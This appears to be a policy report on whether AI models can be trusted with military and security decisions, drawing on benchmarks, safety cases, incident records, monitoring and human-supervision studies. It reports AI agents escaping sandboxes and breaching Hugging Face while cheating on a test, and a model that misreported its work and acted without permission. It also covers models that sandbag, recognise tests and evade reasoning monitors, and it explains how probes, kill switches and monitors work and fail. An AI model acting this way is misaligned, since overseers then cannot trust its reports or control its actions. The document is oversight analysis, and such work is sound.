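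*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models recommend doing in a battle, rather than only whether they know the rules. The researchers built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and gave the scenarios to nine models in January and February 2026. Military law experts wrote checklists, which three AI models used to score each plan for tactical quality and legality.

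| Group | Model | Legally compliant decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial models | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Large open models | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% |
| | Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% |
| Models that fit on a laptop | Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% |
| | Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% |

Even the best model broke the rules in 8% of the decisions where a legal constraint applied. If its errors were independent, it would have a 57% chance of at least one violation in ten such decisions. The large commercial models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as misjudging whether an attack was proportionate. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

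Small differences in the table may be due to judging errors. The three judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which were also being tested. On a sample of 27 scenarios, each agreed with human experts between 85% and 93% of the time, so a single judge disagreed with the experts about as often as the best model broke the law. Judging errors can't explain the huge gap between Claude and Llama-3.2-3B, but a difference of 3.5 percentage points is not a good reason for a buyer to choose Claude over GPT-5.4 Pro.

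Performance fell sharply when Li and colleagues made the intelligence worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 for tactical quality with full information. Its score fell to 0.74 when they removed 40% of the sentences and to 0.52 when they removed 60%. Contradictions lowered the score more than gaps did, to 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40% of the tactical data.

Poor information did not make the models more cautious. When details about terrain and nearby civilians were missing, the models often just compared the number of troops on each side. When two reports disagreed, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. A model acting alone should instead stop until it has better information.

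The scoring may have made this look somewhat worse than it was. Plans earned points for their targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops, but not for requesting more intelligence. Human planners also do worse when half of their briefing is missing. Li and colleagues report no results for human officers, so we can't tell whether Claude would do worse than the people it might replace.

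The researchers also tested compression, which stores each of a model's numbers less precisely so that the model can fit onto equipment in the field. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cut Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%. The compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds per decision on average, far longer than the researchers' five-second limit. Only the three smallest models were compressed, so it is unclear how much worse a frontier model would perform after compression. An agency that has tested the full version of a model should not assume that the results apply to a compressed copy.

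When models reasoned step by step before answering, their legal compliance rose slightly, by an average of 3.8 points, and Claude's reached 94.5%. The WARBENCH figures date from early 2026. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-6.2 Astra. These newer models may do better, so the figures can't show how much of the problem remains.

### Choosing targets over a whole conflict

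WARBENCH scores one plan at a time, but a war involves a long series of decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted a 2024 war game by Rivera and colleagues to study how models choose targets. In each game, one model played all six countries in a 14-turn air conflict. On each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from sending a message to bombing a hospital. Drinkall ran 30 games with each of three models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

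Gemini attacked at least one purely civilian target in 16.7% of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 such attacks per game. With six countries taking up to three actions on each of 14 turns, a game can have up to 252 actions, so these attacks could be as little as 1.4% of Llama's actions. At that rate, a commander who reviewed a random sample of 20 actions would probably see nothing wrong, even though most of Llama's games included at least one attack that the law of war forbids.

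The models' choices also became more harmful as the games went on. For strikes on civilian targets and dual-use ones, such as power stations, the average expected number of civilian deaths rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test that stopped after a few turns would have missed much of this increase.

Drinkall describes the work as a proof of concept, and there are good reasons not to take its numbers literally. The list of actions openly included strikes on a refugee camp and a religious gathering, which a real planning system would presumably not offer. He estimated the deaths for each type of target from just three historical attacks. The only statistically clear difference in the number of attacks on civilian targets was between Llama and Gemini.

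All three models are now old. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had replaced Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro by early 2026. The newer Gemini still broke legal constraints 15% of the time in WARBENCH, but the two tests are too different to show whether Google's models have improved.

### Differences between these tests and the field

A government buyer can learn more from a bad result in these tests than from a good one. If a model approves a strike on a hospital when the briefing is complete and nobody is trying to fool it, the buyer has little reason to expect it to do better in a real war. A model that passes may still fail under conditions the tests left out.

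The most important omission from Li and colleagues' study is an opponent who deliberately deceives the model. They inserted contradictory reports at random, but a real opponent would choose the ones most likely to mislead it.

The tests also used public models, while armed forces may use adapted ones. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for military planning. The adaptation might have made it more accurate about the law of war than the ordinary Llama, or more likely to recommend strikes, so a buyer would have to test Defense Llama itself.

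Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi.

### Will progress make reliability a minor concern?

Models are improving so quickly that an agency might reasonably consider waiting a year or two for them to become reliable. Some evidence supports waiting. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" on its easy questions over the previous six months. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter research tasks in seven months.

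Consistency can improve faster than peak ability. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times each on the same fault-diagnosis cases. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved on some runs and not on others fell from 32–36% for Luna to 7–8% for Sol. This pattern may be common once a model can solve most of the cases in a test, because further progress then has to come mainly from solving them every time.

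Rabanser and colleagues' results point the other way, and they cover many more models over two years. Popular measures of progress can also hide unreliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, introduced a measure of ability based on the length of the tasks a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 scored about 110 minutes. The measure was a fair way to compare models, but no agency would let software handle two-hour jobs unsupervised if it failed half of them.

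Estimates of when agents will be reliable enough depend heavily on how one extends the trend. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the failure rate of OpenAI's agents fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, a cut of about 30%. If it keeps falling by 30% every seven months, it will reach 1% in about six and a half years. The odds of success nearly tripled over the same period, from about 0.3:1 to about 0.85:1. If they keep growing by the same factor every seven months, the failure rate will reach 1% in about two years and eight months. Both estimates rest on the same two measurements, and progress could also speed up or stall. Under either estimate, an agency buying a system in 2027 should plan for frequent failures on work of this kind.

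Progress will probably be uneven as well. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that whether the remaining errors can be eliminated depends on whether anyone can verify the result. If the result can be fully verified, nothing in principle prevents near-perfect reliability. On some tasks, the model lacks only information and could close the gap if it had the right records. If the result can't be verified even with those records, some unreliability is permanent.

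If this is right, models that write software could achieve excellent results in the next few years, because tests can show whether a program works. Models that check benefit claims could improve nearly as much if the agency gives them weekly payroll records instead of quarterly totals. There is less reason to expect such gains in deciding whether 15 civilian deaths are excessive. Experienced military lawyers can disagree about the answer, so there is no reliable answer key for training or grading a model.

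## What evidence besides test results could justify trust in a model?

An agency that can run only 20 realistic trials a day cannot show by testing alone that an agent's error rate is extremely low. The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do worse on a test, which would hide what it can do. Officials therefore need other kinds of evidence, and a way of combining them that lets someone else find the gaps.

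### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Its author starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would make it true, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions behind the evidence. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 killed 167 people. An operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, which takes more thought than following rules written for all platforms.

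Suppose the agency wants its network agent to isolate infected computers at weekends, when no analyst is on shift. The agency can't defend a claim as broad as "the agent is safe", so it makes a narrower one. For the next 60 days, this version of the agent may isolate office laptops at weekends without approval. The agency claims that the agent will isolate no more than two healthy laptops in a weekend, that it won't interrupt benefit payments, and that everyone will have a working laptop by 10 a.m. on Monday. To stay within the two-laptop limit, the agent must wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of clean machines.

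| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary conditions, the agent isolates at most two healthy laptops in a weekend | For 13 weekends it recorded what it would have done, and analysts checked the records on Mondays | The next nine weekends will be like the last 13 |
| It can't isolate the servers that pay benefits | Engineers put a separate block in the network equipment and failed to get past it | The list of servers is complete |
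| Outsiders can't steer it (weakest link) | Hired attackers tried for two weeks and failed | Real attackers are no better than the hired ones |
| Staff can reconnect every laptop by 10 a.m. on Monday | They managed it in two rehearsals | Enough staff come to work |

The agency has no good reason to believe the assumption about attackers. Someone who plants instructions in a log file that the agent reads might get it to isolate every laptop in the ministry. The whole claim is true only if all four parts are, so the weakest part matters most. If officials give the weakest part an 80% chance of being true and the others 99% each, and the parts are independent, the whole claim has a 78% chance. Making the other three certain would raise this only to 80%, while raising the weakest to 95% would bring it to 92%.

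More practice attacks might not achieve that. It would be easier to change the system so that less depends on the weak part, for instance by adding a separate counter that ends the agent's authority after 20 isolations in a weekend. An attacker who took control could then strand 20 people instead of thousands. He would probably choose the 20 best able to stop him, so the security team's laptops should go on the blocked list too. The agency would have to soften its promise of two laptops to cover this case. The cap would also stop the agent after 20 isolations in a mass attack with 2,000 infected machines, when letting it act alone would help most.

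The claim doesn't cover infections the agent misses, because nobody isolates anything at weekends now, so a miss leaves the network no worse off than it would be without the agent. That stops being true if the agency cuts its other defences because it has the agent.

A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so many years.

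Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at the evaluation group METR but was giving her own views. She argues that companies' claims about whether a powerful model might undermine human control are too imprecise to verify or disprove, because there are no settled methods for measuring this. She would rather have outsiders investigate and publish concrete evidence than audit a structured case. Her objection is strong against claims about what a model is trying to do, but much weaker against the claim about the benefits servers, since any engineer can test that claim by trying to get past the block.

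### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has introduced safety cases since an incident in July 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages for a model (research, use by staff, and release), with a safety review required to move from one to the next.

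In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that runs agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, a central service called Control Room checks that the job still has permission. Output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and no job gets any if Control Room fails. Linking a safety case to a running job makes the case harder to forget than if it were only filed away.

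These research cases address a different question from a ministry's, because a model that stays inside its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) may still be bad at telling infected laptops from healthy ones. OpenAI also judges its own evidence, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decisions. A government buyer could ask to see the containment evidence but would have to write the rest of the case itself.

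### Running in parallel with people

Before giving an agent any authority, an agency can have it decide real cases alongside the staff who now handle them. The agency acts only on the staff's decisions and records the agent's. Staff must decide each case before seeing the agent's answer, which may otherwise influence them.

Suppose the agent and the analysts assess the same 600 alerts and agree on 570. A senior analyst investigates the other 30 and finds that the agent was right in 18 and the analysts in 12. This is decent evidence that the agent is at least as good as the analysts on the cases where they differ, but it doesn't show whether both were wrong on any of the 570. In Michigan, the fraud investigators and the computer would often have agreed because both used the same averaged wages. The senior analyst should therefore also check a random sample of the agreed cases against evidence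 that neither side used, such as a full examination of the laptop.

Parallel running is cheap and safe, and it uses real cases. But because the agent never acts, the agency can't see how anyone would respond to its actions. If the agent took a laptop off the network, for example, an intruder might notice and move to another. Weapons are even harder to evaluate this way. A drone's software could record what it would have attacked while a person chose the targets, but the military would seldom learn what the objects that nobody attacked were.

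### Authority in stages

The agency could next let the agent isolate laptops during office hours, with an analyst watching, and extend this to weekends if the results are good. Mistakes at each stage do little enough harm that the agency can learn from them. California licenses driverless cars in stages too, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service.

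California can also take permits back. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. Granting authority in stages depends on honest records, which usually come from the organisation seeking more authority.

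A model's authority to act alone should also expire on a fixed date, or sooner if the model changes, so that the agency has to justify renewing it. Anthropic (2025) similarly limited an early assessment of sabotage risk to specific models, covering Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a good reason not to let one model's authority pass to the next version. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. If it had gone ahead, an agency that had approved "the current Astra" would have received a model less fit to work alone than the one it had tested.

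Expanding an agent's authority in stages works best for catching common, visible mistakes. If an agent isolates laptops during office hours for a year without trouble, that is poor evidence of how it would handle a mass attack. An attacker who discovers how to fool the agent also has a strong reason to wait until it has more authority.

### Incident records

A record of real failures can reveal problems that no tester thought to look for. But a clean record is only as reliable as the search for failures. In 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had accessed other organisations' systems without authorization. The outside firm that built the tests had misconfigured them, so Claude was on the open internet even though its instructions said it was in a simulation.

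The original scan missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the original scan, although it relies on a Claude model's review.

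Safeguards can fail without leaving an incident to record. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

Engineers can also turn an old incident into a test. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face break-in with its new monitoring switched on, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what had happened when it built the monitors, so they should have passed this test. Their response to a new escape in September is stronger evidence. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three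 minutes later. Eighteen minutes was quick enough in that case, but the network agent could disconnect many computers in that time.

### Looking inside the model

A language model turns text into large sets of numbers, called activations, as it works towards an answer. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these activations that tend to accompany some behaviour, such as deception. OpenAI uses probes as its first layer of monitoring. Other models then review the suspect agent's written reasoning and tool use, and decide whether a person should review the case.

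Probes are attractive because they don't depend on what the model writes. That matters more as written reasoning becomes less reliable. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi.

Anthropic used research on Claude Opus 4.6's internal workings, along with audits and simulated situations, to argue that the model had no consistent hidden goals. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* notes that the company did not rule out rare misbehaviour that only certain situations trigger, and an enemy would look for those situations. Researchers train probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of particular behaviour, on examples they already know about, so a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence against new kinds of misbehaviour.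 For now, an agency can reasonably stop a model because of warning signs in its internal workings, but the absence of such signs does not justify letting it act alone.

### How aviation approves software

Nobody can test flight-control software for long enough to show that it will fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion hours, so aviation regulators rely heavily on evidence of how engineers built it. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software by the harm a failure could do. It sets 26 objectives for software whose failure would have minor effects and 71 for the most critical software. People independent of the developers must check 30 of those 71.

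Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and all the code back to a requirement. They must also show that tests exercised the program's logic. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. To show that each condition affects the result, the testers need a case in which both conditions are true, and one for each condition in which only that condition is false.

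Evidence that a system meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. The software that pushed down the nose of Boeing's 737 MAX met its specification, but it relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract a malfunction. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

A language model can't meet such a standard, because no engineer wrote its billions of internal numbers and nobody can trace them to requirements. The block that keeps the network agent away from benefits servers could meet it, and so could the counter that stops the agent after 20 isolations. An agency can base most of its safety case on ordinary software like this.

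Aviation's emphasis on process also helps against deliberate attacks. An attacker who poisons a model's training data can make the model behave perfectly until a particular signal appears in its input, a fault that ordinary tests will probably miss. Records of where the data came from and who could alter it give investigators a chance of finding the fault.

### Driverless taxis and enemies

Regulators of driverless taxis can look at results on the road. Waymo, for example, reports 95% fewer serious crashes than it would expect from human drivers. That figure is open to fair criticism because the company chooses the benchmark and does the calculations itself, but the insurance institute's independent study also found far fewer crashes overall.

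Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. In late 2025, the Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Waymo recalled its software over the fault, which crash figures would not have revealed. Crash rates also reflect help from remote staff as well as the software's own driving, because the cars can request help in difficult situations. During a power cut in San Francisco that December, so many cars requested help with dark traffic lights at once that the replies came late and some cars blocked the streets.

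An enemy would cause that kind of failure deliberately, by cutting the power or jamming the link. In 2023, some San Franciscans had already discovered that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The cars' millions of safe miles hadn't revealed this weakness because nobody had been trying it while they built up that record.

The main thing a military can borrow from Waymo is its procedure of starting in a small area, comparing results with those of people doing the same job, and expanding slowly. Waymo's crash rate is less useful as a model, because it predicts future crashes only while other road users keep behaving as they did. A military also has good reason to keep its failures secret from the enemy, which would prevent outsiders from checking its figures as the insurance institute checked Waymo's.

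### Independent evaluation

An independent reviewer can catch errors that a developer overlooks or would rather not see. The Pentagon evaluates each new Claude model itself, but a group with access to a developer's internal records can also check how the developer reached its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

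Independent evaluators have since gained more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which METR had access to internal models and their raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its findings. The company said evaluators need expertise and should hold no equity in the firm they assess.

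It is hard to make evaluators independent of the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that is also its business partner, and Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also depends on the companies' continued cooperation.

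The small number of evaluators is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Secrecy may be a bigger limit. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's pace of progress, and that the company then redacted their most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. That may well be true, but without it readers have to trust METR's judgment. A defence ministry could make seeing the evidence a condition of buying the model.

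### METR's October 2026 review

The most useful example for a government buyer is METR's review of the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August. One part of the report assesses whether misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic built the argument from numbered claims, much like a safety case. It argued that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. It also argued that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The limitations it listed include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that they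 recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

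They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is the most serious criticism, because a method that nearly always gives the same answer provides little information. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and Anthropic's method would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk were low and 60% of the time if it were high. A "low" rating would then reduce the official's estimate only to about 6.6%. If the method missed a high risk just 5% of the time, the same rating would reduce the estimate to about 0.6%.

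The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, without the deeper access that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Since the published findings are so critical, the veto probably did little to soften them.

METR and Anthropic were judging the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which is a much narrower question than whether a model is ready to act alone. An agent could pose almost no such risk and still regularly isolate the wrong laptop.

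### Assurance that expires

If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, that assurance weakens as its capabilities improve. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR based its agreement about Claude Opus 4 partly on the model's limited capabilities. A year and several models later, limited capabilities were still the main basis for assurance.

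An argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability may not hold for long. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. If a model in July was a year away from some dangerous ability at the old pace, it would be six months away at the new one. An official who had approved the model for a year would spend the last six months relying on an argument that no longer held.

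Developers may not notice when the margin disappears. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

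Giving a model authority also shrinks the margin, because the model then needs less skill to do harm. The agency's agent already has permission to disconnect things from the network, while an agent without access would have to break in first. Anthropic has written that the harm it worries about would be "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight.

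An agency can prepare for this by marking every part of its safety case that depends on something the model can't do. For example, the block on the benefits servers may hold today because the agent can't find a way around it, but a more capable version might find an administrator's password in an old email. The agency should keep the password somewhere the agent can't read, and have each new version try to get past the block before giving it any authority. A failed attempt would be reassuring, unless the new version had recognised the test and held back.

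## Does human supervision make up for an unreliable model?

An agency that can't show a model is reliable may still use it and have a person review its answers. Whether this works depends on how many of the model's mistakes the reviewer catches and how many of its correct answers the reviewer wrongly overrules. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 vehicles into military and civilian and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes and overrules 1% of the correct answers cuts the errors to about 20. If the reviewer overrules 10% of the correct answers instead, the total rises to 105, so the agency would have made fewer errors without a reviewer.

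### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. This bias can lead a person to act on the machine's bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

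Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

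Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to trust it too much. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the rate by less than two percentage points, even though that description was the best information participants had about the AI's quality.

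But changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many people probably should have taken more advice. The 23% figure measures how much people relied on advice, and only part of that was automation bias.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated the effects of good and bad advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test in the earlier survey. It focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice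 as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. This fits Horowitz's view that soldiers have good reason to match their trust to the evidence. Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues classify about 45% of trials in both groups as rejections of correct AI advice, which would make aversion much more common than bias. The 45% figure is probably too high. The number of trials is about what you would expect if they counted every easy round with AI advice, including those where the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

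These experiments gave people better conditions for judging a machine's advice than much real supervision does. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first. The experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission.

Kahn and colleagues describe the cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its adviser only classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and was not a language model. A language model can also give reasons, which might help a reviewer find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

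Better models may also make people worse supervisors. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong and its reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, so 2% of cases end in an uncaught mistake. The supplier then cuts the model's error rate to 2%, but the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only 20% of them. Tests of the model alone would show a fivefold improvement, but uncaught mistakes would fall only from 2% of cases to 1.6%.

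### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. The crew authorises each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the computer fires unless the crew stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly jets and killed three people.

The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait in March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British board of inquiry. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

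The crew had the authority to stop the computer's mistake but little information or training that would have helped them recognise it. The board found several reasons why they didn't correct it. They received no signal identifying the Tornado as friendly. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover those from all over the world, and the jet's descent matched them. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. The Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

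About ten days later, another Patriot battery misidentified a US Navy Hornet as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Scharre's later account, this battery was in automatic mode, so the computer fired as soon as the crew had followed an order to make the launchers ready.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for more operator involvement and control. It noted that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If every flight had come within range, mistaking one in 1,000 for a missile would have produced about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

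### What is known about the Minab strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

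The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US records still listed it as a Guard facility. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that a wall had separated the school from the compound for about a decade and that the school had its own website. Bloomberg found that one US analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but had recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that, according to the New York Times, targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show a school. This is puzzling because a commercial image from 2018 already shows painted walls and play markings.

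The evidence about AI comes mainly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, which had not been published by late October. They told Bloomberg that the site went into Palantir's Maven Smart System with its old label and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

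If the officials are right, staff took the lack of a warning to mean that somebody or something had checked the site. That would be an error of omission, the kind that the aircraft experiments could not measure.

In March, however, former officials blamed the people who gather intelligence and review satellite images, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. Both accounts could be true. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-checks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Software can evidently help with these checks, but some officers seem to have assumed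 that it was already doing them.

The reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Maven used Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times, but nobody has shown publicly whether Claude processed this target. No public record shows who approved the strike or what they looked at before approving it. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That is plausible, but the approval records would be stronger evidence than his belief.

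Another possible check was a review by Central Command's civilian-harm team, but the Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have identified the school.

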